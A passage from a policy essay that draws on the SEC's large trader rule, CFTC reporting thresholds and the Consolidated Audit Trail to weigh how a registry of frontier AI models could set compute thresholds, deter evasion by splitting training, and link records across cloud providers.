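Rising share prices explain part of this growth. The S&P 500 was near 1,300 when the SEC adopted the rule in July 2011 and above 6,500 by late 2025. A fund that traded $4 million of the index's stocks a day in 2011 would reach the $20 million limit today by trading the same number of shares. But prices had risen perhaps only two- or threefold when the SEC made its estimate of 6,600, more than sixteen times the forecast, so the original forecast was probably far too low even for the market of 2011. A regulator choosing a threshold for a new kind of registry should expect similar errors, because nobody has yet collected data on how many people the threshold would cover.

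In its April 2026 concept release, the SEC asked whether to raise all four limits fivefold, to $100 million or 10 million shares a day and $1 billion or 100 million shares a month. It also asked whether to exempt people who cross a limit only once or rarely. It had rejected both ideas in 2011, when one commenter proposed the same $100 million daily limit. The SEC said then that it still wanted to identify people who trade rarely but in huge amounts. It has not yet changed the limits. Its November 2026 proposal mainly concerns who should run and pay for the audit trail, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

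A fivefold rise in the dollar limits would roughly restore their 2011 value relative to share prices. The same rise in the share limits is harder to justify because average volume in US stocks has only about doubled, from roughly 8 billion shares a day in 2011 to about 17 billion in 2025. Options trading, which also counts toward the share limits, has grown faster, however. Raising the limits would save only a modest amount. In 2021 the SEC estimated that a first filing cost about $6,000 and a year's updates about $1,900, or some $26 million a year for all large traders.

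The SEC has considered a similar change to Form 13F, on which investment managers disclose their holdings. Managers must file if they hold at least $100 million in listed shares, a threshold that dates from the 1970s. In 2020 the SEC proposed a much higher threshold, which would have removed almost 90 percent of filers while still covering 90 percent of the value of the holdings, according to JD Supra's *SEC Proposes to Increase 13F Threshold*. The SEC would have asked the remaining managers for more detail (SEC 2020). The proposal met heavy opposition and the SEC shelved it, but it shows that a regulator may lose little coverage by raising a threshold when a few firms do most of the business, and training compute at the frontier is at least as concentrated.

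### The futures regulator's separate limits

The CFTC also collects reports on large traders, but it sets a separate reporting threshold for each type of contract. The threshold is 150 contracts for wheat and 2,000 for ten-year Treasury notes, for example, and 25 for commodities without their own threshold. A wheat contract covers 5,000 bushels and a Treasury note contract covers $100,000 of notes, so the thresholds correspond to 750,000 bushels of wheat and $200 million of notes. A position that could distort the wheat market would have little effect on the market for Treasury notes, so a single dollar threshold would be too high for wheat or too low for Treasury notes.

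The CFTC measures what a trader holds at the end of the day rather than how much the trader has bought and sold. If a customer's position in a contract reaches the reporting level, the broker or clearing firm must report it to the CFTC by 9 a.m. on the next business day, and must report again for each day the position stays at or above that level. The trader fills out a form about its identity and business only when the CFTC asks. According to the CFTC's *Supporting Statement for Revised Information Collection* (2024), the reports are meant to give the agency enough information for market and financial surveillance.

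Unlike the SEC's rule, this arrangement doesn't rely on traders to notice that they have crossed a limit and come forward. But it misses anyone who trades heavily all day and holds nothing at the close, because they never reach a position limit. In 2013, the CFTC added a separate test based on daily trading volume.

President Biden's executive order on AI moved toward separate limits by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, compared with 10^26 for other models. The reasoning is similar to the CFTC's, since a biology model could be dangerous at a size that would be ordinary for a chatbot. A government could add thresholds for other fields, but it would have to define each field and find evidence of where the danger begins. That is harder for AI than for the wheat market, which is much better understood.

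### Calculating training compute

Developers can estimate training compute before they start, using a standard formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to run the model, and about four more to work out how to adjust the model. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical models and to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024.

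| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller example | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Larger example | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |

The larger example would therefore count as a potential systemic risk in the European Union but fall outside the American laws. It would have to be trained on almost 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

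DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so it takes much less compute to train. Putting the total into the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25, which is eighteen times the correct figure and well above the European threshold. A registry that asked only for a model's size could easily make this mistake, so it should also ask for the number of active parameters or for the compute itself.

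The formula covers only pretraining, the main stage of training. Developers then improve the model in other ways, notably by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, write that pretraining once took roughly 99 percent of the compute, but that industry observers now put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent. If so, the smaller example would need 7.0 to 7.9 × 10^24 operations in total. It would cross the European threshold only if the later stages took more than 37 percent of the total. That is more plausible than it used to be, since many observers expect their share to grow.

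Ball and Ramakrishnan list other cases that raise questions about what to count. A developer may have used one model to write training data for another, restarted a failed run from a saved copy, or tried a technique that turned out to be useless. A future model might also keep learning while people use it, which would make it hard to separate training the model from running it.

Counting the compute used to run a model for its users could make a compute threshold almost meaningless, because the threshold would then measure the model's popularity rather than its capability. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the smaller example would reach 10^25 operations after processing about 26 trillion tokens. A popular service that handled a trillion tokens a day would reach that total in less than a month.

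Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions can be answered, but that the law would need detailed answers and might have to change them often. They also worry that states will define compute differently, so that a model could be covered in one state but not another. The SEC faced similar questions about what counts as a transaction. It answered most of them in a list of eight exclusions and dealt with later problems through exemptions. In SB 53, California has already settled one of the AI questions by counting reinforcement learning and other later changes to a model. I expect counting rules to make AI registries harder to run but not unworkable, though the rules will need revision more often than the SEC's did.

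### How well compute tracks capability

A more basic objection is that compute, even when measured precisely, may be a poor guide to what a model can do. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a model is trained with 10^26 operations, a developer could match it with 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth of the amount that triggers the American laws.

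Reinforcement learning has widened the gap. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained this way to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o1-mini did better than many frontier models at coding and math, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. A few months later o3-mini, another small model, matched the full-size o1 in both fields. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, which performed about as well as o1 on many math and coding tests when it appeared in January 2025. R1 was probably below even the European threshold, unless the additional training took about twice as much compute as training V3 had.

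Inference compute, the compute a model uses while answering, also matters. A reasoning model often does better with more time to think, but its training compute stays the same however long it thinks. A developer can also run dozens of small models together on one task. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a group is less dangerous than one large model merely because each member took less compute to train.

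Newer models are not always trained with more compute than older ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which had come out about five months earlier.

The threshold can also catch too many models. As computing gets cheaper, companies far behind the frontier will be able to afford 10^26 operations. The drafters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, tried to prevent this by covering only models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million. The SEC's limits, too, have mostly erred by catching too many traders. They measure trading itself, such as $20 million of trades, so more efficient software doesn't let anyone become a big trader while trading less. Compute is only a proxy for capability, so a fixed compute threshold can both miss dangerous models and cover harmless ones.

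The argument for using compute as the trigger is that the alternatives have important drawbacks. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, but may not know what the model can do until training ends. Ball and Ramakrishnan, two of the compute threshold's sharper critics, concede that nobody has found a better proxy among models' properties. They also point out that a rule triggered by dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them.

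How much the inaccuracy matters depends on what a company must do once it crosses the threshold. A badly set threshold for a license could stop a harmless model or let a dangerous one through without review, whereas a badly set threshold for a short registration form would take up a few days of somebody's time or leave out a model that the government may hear about in other ways. For a registry alone, it therefore seems reasonable to set the compute threshold fairly low and accept some unnecessary filings.

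### Registering the model or the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their sample language would cover a developer that had spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US firms build frontier systems. They chose spending partly because legislators can follow it more easily than technical changes in training, and because a high enough threshold would exempt start-ups.

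They also argue that many of the risks are not tied to any single model. A company might let a rival steal an important algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such failures. It might use a powerful model internally, combined with weaker models that no threshold covers, to trade in financial markets. A registry of companies could collect information on all of this, which would have no natural place in a registry of models. Regulators supervise banks as companies in much the same way, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product dangerous.

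The large trader rule partly supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's view. The SEC registers persons, not trades, and a single Form 13H covers everything the person does in the market. But activity still triggers registration. The day trader with $1 million would be a large trader, while a pension fund with a trillion dollars would not be if it rarely traded. Ball and Ramakrishnan go further by basing the trigger on the company as well, using the size of its budget.

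A spending test could also miss a developer that trains strong models cheaply, the same failure its proponents find in compute thresholds. Their definition of the relevant research depends on whether a company aims to match or surpass typical human reasoning, and a company could dispute that more easily than a count of operations. They expect the $1 billion figure to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, which is plausible, but like the SEC's $20 million, it is a fixed dollar amount, and the AI industry is growing fast.

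A registry could require a company to register if it either trained a model above a compute threshold or spent more than a set amount. The company would then describe all its important models in one filing. An efficient developer with a small budget might still cross the compute threshold, and a rich one with many small models would cross the spending threshold. DeepSeek might have fallen below both thresholds, which is a reason to have another way to add companies to the registry.

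### Keeping the threshold up to date

Indexing a limit can stop it from drifting. The SEC could set the daily dollar limit at 0.01 percent of average trading and publish the new figure every year, so that market growth alone would not lengthen the register. This suits securities because a $20 million order has less effect in a bigger market. Indexing suits AI less well, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a competitor trains a larger one. If an AI regulator set its threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, it would gradually stop requiring registration for models that were dangerous enough to register when they were new.

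A regulator can instead review the threshold on a schedule. The 2020 Form 13F proposal called for SEC staff to do this every five years, which may be often enough for share prices. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of progress, the compute needed for a given performance would fall almost threefold in one year and about 180-fold in five. California's law wisely calls for yearly recommendations on its definitions, starting by January 1, 2027. But a review also needs someone with the power to change the threshold, and in California the legislature would still have to act on the recommendations.

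The European Commission can also designate individual models as systemic risks even if their training used fewer than 10^25 operations, based on factors such as test results and how many businesses use them. Designation is the best way to cover a model like R1, whose capabilities would have been obvious soon after release. The SEC, by contrast, can exempt people from the large trader rule by order but cannot use the rule to designate someone who trades below the limits. However, designation is slow, and a company may contest it. The regulator also has to know about the model, and it is unlikely to find out early if the developer only uses the model internally.

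## Staying below the threshold, and how unregistered actors are found

Rule 13h-1 relies on traders to add up their own trades and register when they reach a threshold. Some traders have never heard of the rule, and others would rather stay off the SEC's list. The SEC therefore banned the most obvious way to avoid the thresholds and gave brokers a small role in finding traders who should have registered.

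Nobody may divide trading among several accounts to avoid registering. Since traders already have to add up the trading in all their accounts, this ban mostly removes an excuse. It doesn't help the SEC notice a trader who ignores it.

### What brokers must do

Brokers must watch for customers the rule calls Unidentified Large Traders. These customers have not given the broker a large trader ID (LTID), the number the SEC issues on registration, but the broker "knows or has reason to know" that they are large traders. The SEC required brokers to start this monitoring on November 1, 2013, nearly two years after it began requiring traders to register.

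A broker that finds a customer who may be an unregistered large trader must record the customer's name, address, taxpayer number and account opening date, and give the SEC this information and the customer's trades on request. The broker can keep trading for the customer. When the SEC was drafting the rule, a trade association warned that a duty to stop would drive these customers to less diligent brokers. The broker also doesn't have to determine whether the customer is a large trader, and often couldn't. For example, a customer might trade $22 million in a day but not have to register because someone else made the trading decisions.

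The rule includes a safe harbor, a provision that protects a broker from blame if it meets certain conditions. The broker must not actually know that the customer is a large trader. It must also have procedures reasonably designed to:

- find customers who have not identified themselves but whose trades through the broker reach a limit, using names, taxpayer numbers and other information in its own records to connect their accounts
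- treat those customers as Unidentified Large Traders
- tell them that they may have to register

A broker whose customers trade far below the limits can skip the procedures and rely on what it knows about them. FINRA's list of effective practices includes asking new institutional customers for their LTID when they open an account and monitoring customer accounts daily.

The warning to the customer may be the most useful part of this arrangement. Many people who trade $20 million in a day for the first time have probably never read Rule 13h-1, and a letter from their broker costs almost nothing. A warning will do little to stop someone who knows the rule and wants to avoid it.

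### Trading through several brokers

Suppose a trader trades $12 million a day through each of two brokers. The $24 million total is above the daily threshold, but each broker sees only half of it. A broker doesn't have to ask about a customer's trading at other firms, even if it knows the customer has accounts there.

Both brokers should notice this trader on the seventeenth trading day of the month, when the total at each would reach $204 million, above the monthly limit. A more careful trader could trade $9 million a day at each of three brokers, or $27 million a day in total. Over 21 trading days that comes to $567 million, nearly three times the monthly limit, but each broker would see only $189 million and would never have a reason to act.

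Congress wrote this gap into the 1990 statute that authorized the rule. The statute lets the SEC require reports on customers whom a broker has reason to know are large traders, but only based on trades made through that broker. The SEC could have required brokers to ask customers about their other accounts, but an evasive trader could have lied.

The Financial Information Forum, an industry group of brokers, exchanges and technology companies, called the monitoring "ineffective" for this reason and suggested using the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) instead. Each customer has a coded identifier in the CAT, the CAT Customer ID (CCID), which is the same at every broker. The SEC could therefore add up the trades under each CCID and check whether any of the customer's accounts had an LTID. In the example with three brokers, the SEC would find $27 million in trades a day and no LTID, and could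 then ask the brokers who the customer was. The group's argument is sound, although its members would have benefited from no longer having to do the monitoring.

Brokers had been reporting LTIDs to the CAT since April 2021. In March 2026 the SEC approved changes that removed them to save money. A month later the SEC asked the public whether it could still find Unidentified Large Traders this way without the LTIDs.

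The SEC could probably find unregistered large traders, but it would take more work. It can still add up trading by CCID, a coded customer identifier, but the database no longer shows which of the customers above a limit have registered. Most customers on a list of those above the limit would have done nothing wrong, since more than 12,000 large traders file updates each year. Staff would have to get the names from brokers and compare them with the Form 13H filings, unless the SEC found a way to match the taxpayer numbers on the forms to CCIDs. Central data would also miss an adviser who trades for hundreds of small clients, unless the records linked every account to the adviser as well as the client.

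### Customers behind other firms

Some large traders are unknown even to the broker that handles their orders. A foreign bank may trade for hundreds of clients through a single account at a US broker, called an omnibus account. The broker sees only the bank's name and the clients' combined trades. If the total reaches a limit, the broker tells the bank that it may be a large trader, and the bank has to work out whether it is. It may not be, because the clients are making the trading decisions. A client who trades $30 million a day through the bank must file Form 13H and name the bank on it, but the broker has no duty to find out that this client exists.

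The SEC knowingly accepted this gap. The Senate committee behind the 1990 law had written that it did not expect brokers to report owners they don't normally record, and specifically mentioned people who trade through foreign banks. European and Swiss banking associations said that foreign privacy laws might stop a US broker from collecting the names. Some countries' laws may also make it hard for traders themselves to file. The SEC thought that traders could nearly always waive the protection of these laws, and offered to consider exemptions for any who could not.

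### SEC actions for failing to register

The SEC brought its first known case over Form 13H in July 2023, almost twelve years after it adopted the rule. The case, *In the Matter of Cantor Fitzgerald & Co* (2023), concerned a New York broker-dealer that was also a large trader. Cantor filed its first Form 13H in November 2011 but no annual update until March 2021. As a broker, it also failed to identify more than 100 accounts with heavy trading. Its procedures called for staff to review daily and monthly reports of customers' trading. Cantor produced both, but nobody reviewed the monthly report, and the daily report that staff reviewed left out much of the trading.

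SEC examiners found the problem on a visit in April 2019. That June, Cantor promised to set up better monitoring, but it still had not done so when the examiners returned in March 2021. It settled for $1.4 million without admitting or denying the findings. In October 2023, FINRA cautioned the firm for failing to identify 16 large traders in the daily report, among other lapses (FINRA, 2024), although that trading may have occurred before the settlement.

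The next two cases came on September 17, 2024, when the SEC settled with 11 investment managers that had failed to disclose their holdings on Form 13F. Two of them had also never filed Form 13H:

| Firm | Large trader since | First Form 13H | How the failure came to light | Penalty for Form 13H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor Fitzgerald, broker-dealer | 2011 or earlier | November 2011, then no annual update until 2021 | SEC examinations | $1.4 million, including its failures as a broker |
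| NEPC, Boston adviser with $95 billion under management | December 2019 or earlier | March 2024 | It told the SEC | None |
| Nationale-Nederlanden, Polish pension manager with $15.8 billion | July 2013 | April 2024 | It told the SEC | None |

NEPC paid $725,000, but only for its missing Forms 13F, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of NEPC, LLC* (2024). The firm reported its Form 13H failure while the SEC was already investigating the missing Forms 13F. The Polish manager paid nothing, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Nationale-Nederlanden Powszechne Towarzystwo Emerytalne S.A* (2024), although it had been a large trader in most of the previous eleven years. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Fried Frank Discusses SEC Charges for Form 13F and Rule 13H*, lawyers who advise such firms wrote that they knew of no earlier Form 13H case except Cantor's.

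Three cases in thirteen years are very few for a register of more than 10,000 traders. This could mean either that nearly everyone complies or that the SEC rarely looks. The unexpected growth of the register suggests that many people file without being prompted. But Form 13H has never been a priority for the SEC, and it is unlikely to become one soon. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the SEC's enforcement leaders rank reporting failures below fraud, and that one of them said of honest mistakes that a firm corrects, "those are not the cases we are looking at."

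Of the three cases, SEC examiners discovered one, and the firms themselves reported the other two. None of the orders mentions a broker's warning or a search of trading data. The Polish manager was a large trader for about a decade before it filed, so either no broker told it to register or it took no notice. All three firms are established institutions that seem to have been careless, and in its orders the SEC does not accuse any of them of hiding. The cases therefore provide almost no evidence of how many people evade the rule on purpose, or whether the SEC could catch them.

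The SEC's leniency toward firms that come forward makes sense for a register, whose main purpose is to get people onto the list. But a firm that can wait ten years and pay nothing when it confesses has little reason to hurry unless it thinks somebody might find it first.

### Avoiding a compute threshold

AI developers could split their activity in much the same way. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, as in California. A developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations at one cloud company, saves the weights, moves them to a second company and continues with another 6 × 10^25. The finished model has taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold, but each company has seen only half of the training.

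This would be easier than training in two places at once, which requires the machines to exchange data constantly. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect did train a 10-billion-parameter model on computers spread over three continents, but the run used only about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the American threshold.

A developer could stay below the threshold by splitting training among accounts, providers or affiliates. A law can address this by borrowing the SEC's approach and adding up all the compute used to train a model, whoever supplied or used it. California's law already counts affiliates' revenue toward its $500 million test. Unlike the SEC's limits, a compute total should never reset at the end of a month, because a developer can pause training and resume it later without losing progress.

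Compute thresholds are harder to apply to models built from other developers' models. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another company adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. Training the final model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, but neither company used that many. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the second company generally counts as a provider in its own right only if its changes used more than a third of the original compute, and here they used 22 percent. This rule is reasonable for most small changes, but reinforcement learning can improve a model a great deal with a modest amount of compute.

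A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. In January 2025, DeepSeek used R1's answers to improve smaller models from Meta and Alibaba. Adding R1's training compute to the total for each small model would make little sense, since thousands of developers may train models on one model's output. An AI registry could instead ask developers to name the models they started from or distilled. The registry could then trace related models even when some are below the threshold.

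It isn't clear how many developers would try to evade a threshold. A trader can split orders among brokers with almost no downside, while a developer who keeps a model small to avoid registering may end up with a worse model. The largest companies announce their models and compete on size, so they are unlikely to hide them from a registry that requires only a short form. A company just above the threshold would be more tempted to evade it, as would any company if registration brought audits or a license.

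Foreign developers are a different problem because they may have no duty to register. The SEC could require a Polish pension manager to file because it was trading US-listed securities, and those trades had to pass through a US broker. A Chinese company that trains a model in China on its own chips doesn't need any American firm. The EU avoids this problem by applying its AI Act to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever it was trained.

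If a foreign developer publishes a model's weights, officials can download and test the model. Developers also often disclose how much compute they used, as DeepSeek did for V3. A government could therefore register the model without waiting for the developer to file. But it would have to rely on what the developer chose to publish about the training, and it could not make the developer keep the entry up to date.

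### Cloud providers and chip sellers as a second source

A cloud company is well placed to notice a developer who has not registered. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and training might use 40 percent of that in practice. A run of 10^26 operations would then take about 70 million chip-hours, or 30,000 chips for a little over three months. At $2 per chip-hour, the customer would owe about $140 million. A cloud company could not overlook a customer that large, and would presumably have checked who was paying.

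In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require compute providers to verify the identities of customers who rent large amounts of computing, as banks do with their customers, and report the high-risk ones. The Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 rule would have applied this idea to foreign customers. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required the operator of a large cluster to identify any customer, American or foreign, that rented enough computing to train a covered model, and to find out whether the customer intended to train one. The operator would also have needed the ability to shut down the customer's work, a much stronger power than brokers have over Unidentified Large Traders. SB 53, which California did adopt, has none of these requirements.

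The usual objections to these proposals are cost, privacy, and the risk that customers will move to foreign providers. The cost should be small if the duty covers only customers with bills in the tens of millions of dollars. Privacy matters more, because a cloud company cannot always distinguish training from other heavy computing without looking closely at a customer's work. The company could avoid looking by reporting only who the customer is and how much computing the customer used, and leaving the government to ask what the computing was for. Brokers do roughly the same when they report a customer's trades without deciding whether the customer is a large trader.

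One commenter warned the SEC that the cost of complying with the large trader rule might drive some brokerage business to foreign firms. The SEC replied that the rule's monitoring duties were too limited to have that effect, and noted that futures traders had generally stayed in US markets despite having to report large positions. This reasoning applies less well to AI, because a developer can rent chips in other countries if enough are available there, while someone who wants to trade US shares needs a US market. Agreement among the main countries that host large clusters would help, as would applying the duty to American companies' data centers abroad.

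The main weakness is that a provider, like a broker, sees only its own customers. To catch a developer who splits a run, providers would have to report customers well below the legal threshold to one government office, which would add up the totals. If the threshold were 10^26 operations and providers reported every customer that used 10^25, the office would see both halves of the run in the earlier example. To avoid being reported, a developer would then have to use more than ten providers, moving the model and explaining itself to a new supplier each time. The office would also need a way to recognize the same customer under different company names. Resellers would have to pass on the names of their own large customers, or they would hide those customers the way omnibus accounts hide individual traders.

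Many of the largest developers do not rent all their computing. Google trains its models in its own data centers on chips it designs, so no independent cloud company or chip seller can check what it reports. Microsoft and Amazon rent computing to AI developers in which they also own stakes, so they could be reluctant to report a good customer. Cloud companies would need outside examiners, as brokers do, because a company responsible for watching its customers may neglect its own reporting, as Cantor did with its Form 13H for nine years. No US agency now examines cloud companies for this purpose.

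Chip sales records can help a government find unregistered developers that own their clusters. Few companies make the most advanced chips, and a purchase of 30,000 of them is hard to hide from the seller. But Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, so it may not know where they end up, and a sales record shows what an owner could train but not whether it has done so. A government would therefore have to combine sales records with inspections and reports from employees, who are often outsiders' only source of information about an unreleased model.

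## Identifiers that link one actor's records across firms

A government that collects reports from several cloud companies has to work out which reports concern the same developer. Securities regulators face this problem with every order that passes through more than one firm, because each firm keeps its records under its own numbers. The SEC says in its 2026 concept release that regulators sometimes could not match older records accurately because the records shared no sufficiently precise field. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) uses two sets of identifiers to avoid this problem, one for orders and one for the people behind them.

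### One order from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks broker A to buy 1,000 shares. Broker A sends an order for 600 of them to an exchange, which finds a seller. Broker A sends an order for the other 400 to broker B, but the customer cancels that part before broker B buys any. The firms would send the CAT roughly the following reports. The numbers are invented, and the table omits a few minor reports.

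| Step | Event | Who reports it | Identifiers in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer orders 1,000 shares | Broker A | Order A-17, account F-204 |
| 2 | Broker A sends 600 to the exchange | Broker A | Order A-17, route R-1 |
| 3 | Exchange accepts the 600 | Exchange | Route R-1, order X-900 |
| 4 | Broker A sends 400 to broker B | Broker A | Order A-17, route R-2 |
| 5 | Broker B accepts the 400 | Broker B | Route R-2, order B-55 |
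| 6 | Exchange executes the 600 | Exchange | Order X-900 and the seller's order |
| 7 | Broker B cancels the 400 | Broker B | Order B-55 |

Brokers A and B number the order differently, but both report route R-2, so the CAT's operator can tell that order B-55 is the 400 shares that broker A passed on. Route R-1 links broker A's report to the exchange's in the same way, and both of broker A's routing reports include the original order number, A-17. The operator follows these matches from report to report, which the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) calls a "daisy chain approach". The operator then gives all seven reports a single CAT-Order-ID.

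Only broker A reports anything about the customer, and only in the first report. Broker B may know only that broker A sent the order. Once the chain is complete, regulators can see that the same customer was behind the purchase on the exchange and the canceled order at broker B. If broker B had reported route R-3 by mistake, regulators could not have seen which customer was behind its order.

Linking the records takes several days. Under changes the SEC approved in March 2026, regulators receive the raw records on the second trading day after the event and the finished order histories on the sixth, both about a day later than before. After a market crash, they can request a provisional version sooner, but each request costs $8,000 to $12,000 or more.

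### Clocks

The route numbers show that broker A sent an order before broker B received it, but not whether a customer of broker A placed an order before an unrelated customer of broker C did. For that, regulators depend on the timestamps in each firm's reports.

Brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of the official time at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Exchanges have a tighter limit of 100 microseconds because they process orders faster and every broker's orders meet there. The limit is one second for manual orders, such as those taken by telephone.

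Two brokers' clocks can both be within the limit and still put events in the wrong order. If broker A's clock is 50 milliseconds fast, an order that arrives at exactly 10:00:00 is stamped 10:00:00.050. If broker C's clock is 50 milliseconds slow, an order that arrives there 90 milliseconds later is stamped 10:00:00.040 and appears to have come first. Regulators can therefore be sure which of two events at different brokers came first only when the recorded times are more than 100 milliseconds apart. A signal can travel from Chicago to New York in about four milliseconds, so a trading firm could react to an order several times within that margin.

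### Three identifiers for traders

The account number F-204 in the example is a Firm Designated ID (FDID), which a broker assigns to one trading account. It identifies the account only within that broker's records. A customer's large trader ID (LTID) and CAT Customer ID (CCID) are the same at every broker. The SEC issues LTIDs only to registered large traders, while the CAT's operator assigns a CCID to every customer.

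An FDID must be unique and permanent, but it can't be a customer's real account number. According to guidance on the website of the CAT NMS Plan, the agreement under which the exchanges and FINRA run the system, it must not let anyone make a trade or identify the customer. A broker can change an FDID only in limited circumstances, such as a move to new software, and must report which new number replaces the old one. If a broker takes over another firm's accounts, it reports both firms' FDIDs for each account. It doesn't have to report both when a single customer moves an account, but regulators can still follow that customer by CCID.

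The CCID is the hardest of the three to create, because brokers have to refer to the same customer without consulting each other or sending the customer's taxpayer number. The CAT NMS Plan's *Reference Database Technical Specifications* (2026) describes how this works:

1. The broker puts the customer's Social Security number, including the hyphens, through SHA-256, a public formula that turns any text into a code of 64 characters. This code is the Transformed Identifier (TID). The same number always produces the same TID.
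2. The broker sends the CAT two files. One contains the account's FDID, its type and the customer's role in it, and the other contains the TID. A temporary record number shows which entries belong together.
3. An isolated part of the CAT receives the TID and assigns it a random CCID. If another broker has already reported the same TID, the customer gets the same CCID as before.
4. That part of the system passes on the CCID without the TID. The CAT then attaches the CCID to the customer's FDID, and through the FDID to the customer's orders.

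The third step is necessary because a TID does not protect the Social Security number well. There are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers, so even though nobody can reverse SHA-256 directly, a computer could hash all of them in minutes and look for a match. The operator presumably does something similar on a small scale, since it rejects TIDs made from invalid numbers such as 000-00-0000. A CCID is random, so nobody can work it out from a Social Security number without access to the isolated system.

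Brokers never receive the CCID, and they don't need it to file their reports. A broker that had it would know both a customer's name and the code that identifies that customer's trading at every other firm. If the name and code leaked together, anyone with a copy of the trading records could find all of that customer's trading.

### Where the customer identifier fails

A CCID identifies a taxpayer number rather than a person. The CAT NMS Plan's *Reference Database Reporting Scenarios* (2026) includes cases in which a person and several trusts use the same Social Security number and so share a CCID. If someone owns five companies, each with its own taxpayer number, each company has a different CCID. Regulators can still connect the companies if the broker has reported the owner as an authorized trader on each company's account, because authorized traders have CCIDs too.

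The system is less reliable for foreign customers without a US taxpayer number. Brokers must identify them by the highest-ranked item available on a list that starts with a national registration or tax number, followed by passports and then driver's licenses. But one broker may have a customer's national identity number while another has only a passport, and neither has to check with the other. The customer would then have two CCIDs and look like two people.

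Identifiers also change. If a customer gets a new passport, the broker reports that the new TID replaces the old one, so that regulators can connect them. But if the broker entered the wrong number when it opened the account, it must report a correction without connecting the two TIDs, because the wrong number may belong to someone else. An AI registry would likewise need to distinguish a renamed model from an entry that was wrong from the start.

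### Orders the system cannot link

Suppose three customers ask a broker to buy 300, 500 and 200 shares of the same company. The broker may combine these into one order for 1,000 shares, place it from the broker's own account, and divide the shares among the customers afterwards. The CAT is supposed to connect the combined order, called a representative order, to the three customers' orders, but many firms record customer orders in one system and trade through another, with no direct connection between the two.

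The SEC has excused firms from reporting the connection in those cases. It first granted this relief in December 2020, to last until July 2023, and has extended it repeatedly. The SEC's *Order Extending Temporary Conditional Exemptive Relief* (2026) extended the relief to January 31, 2028. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, had warned that the CAT offered no way to report the connection for some kinds of representative order. It said firms would have to send large numbers of reports that the CAT would reject, stop reporting those orders, or give up common ways of trading.

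Firms must still report the combined order and the customers' orders separately. They also report how many shares each account finally received, but regulators may have to work out which trades those shares came from. This gap is serious because the system's main purpose is to follow a customer's order from start to finish. If the deadline holds, the gap will have lasted more than seven years from the first relief order.

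The CAT also no longer links the quotes of options market makers, which change constantly as share prices move. The SEC removed that requirement in 2024 to save money. These quotes make up about 80 percent of all events in the CAT, so most of what it collects now has no order history. The loss is limited, because a market maker posts these quotes on an exchange for itself and there is usually no chain of brokers to follow.

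### What removing the large trader ID gave up

Before the March 2026 order removed LTIDs from the CAT, an investigator who saw suspicious trades under a CCID could look up the customer's LTID and find the name in the SEC's own files. The investigator could also start with a known large trader and find its trades. Without the LTID, the SEC has to get the name from a broker, which can take weeks.

The order also ended the reporting of Legal Entity Identifiers (LEIs), international codes for companies, and replaced the CAT's customer database with a simpler one. The exchanges and FINRA expected these changes together to save $4 million to $6 million a year in cloud computing and about $7 million in operator's fees, a total of about 7 or 8 percent of the CAT's 2026 budget of $156 million. The changes would cost $2.5 million to $3.5 million and take nine to twelve months. The order gives no separate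 figure for LTIDs, but dropping them probably saved little, because an LTID is one short number in an account record. The SEC expected regulators to send brokers more requests for data, which would use up part of the savings.

SEC staff had found that brokers often omitted LTIDs or reported the wrong ones, so the SEC gave up less than it would have with reliable data. It could also recover some of what it lost, because the new database will let regulators look up a CCID by taxpayer number. Staff could look up the companies that have filed Form 13H and make their own list of registered traders' CCIDs.

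The exchanges and FINRA also asked whether to abolish the CCID. Brokers usually want to report less, but they opposed abolishing it because regulators would have had to send them many more manual requests. The Financial Information Forum said the cost to the industry would greatly exceed the savings. The SEC kept the CCID, and its November 2026 proposal to run the CAT itself would have firms report substantially the same data, according to Legis1.

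### A chain of identifiers for AI

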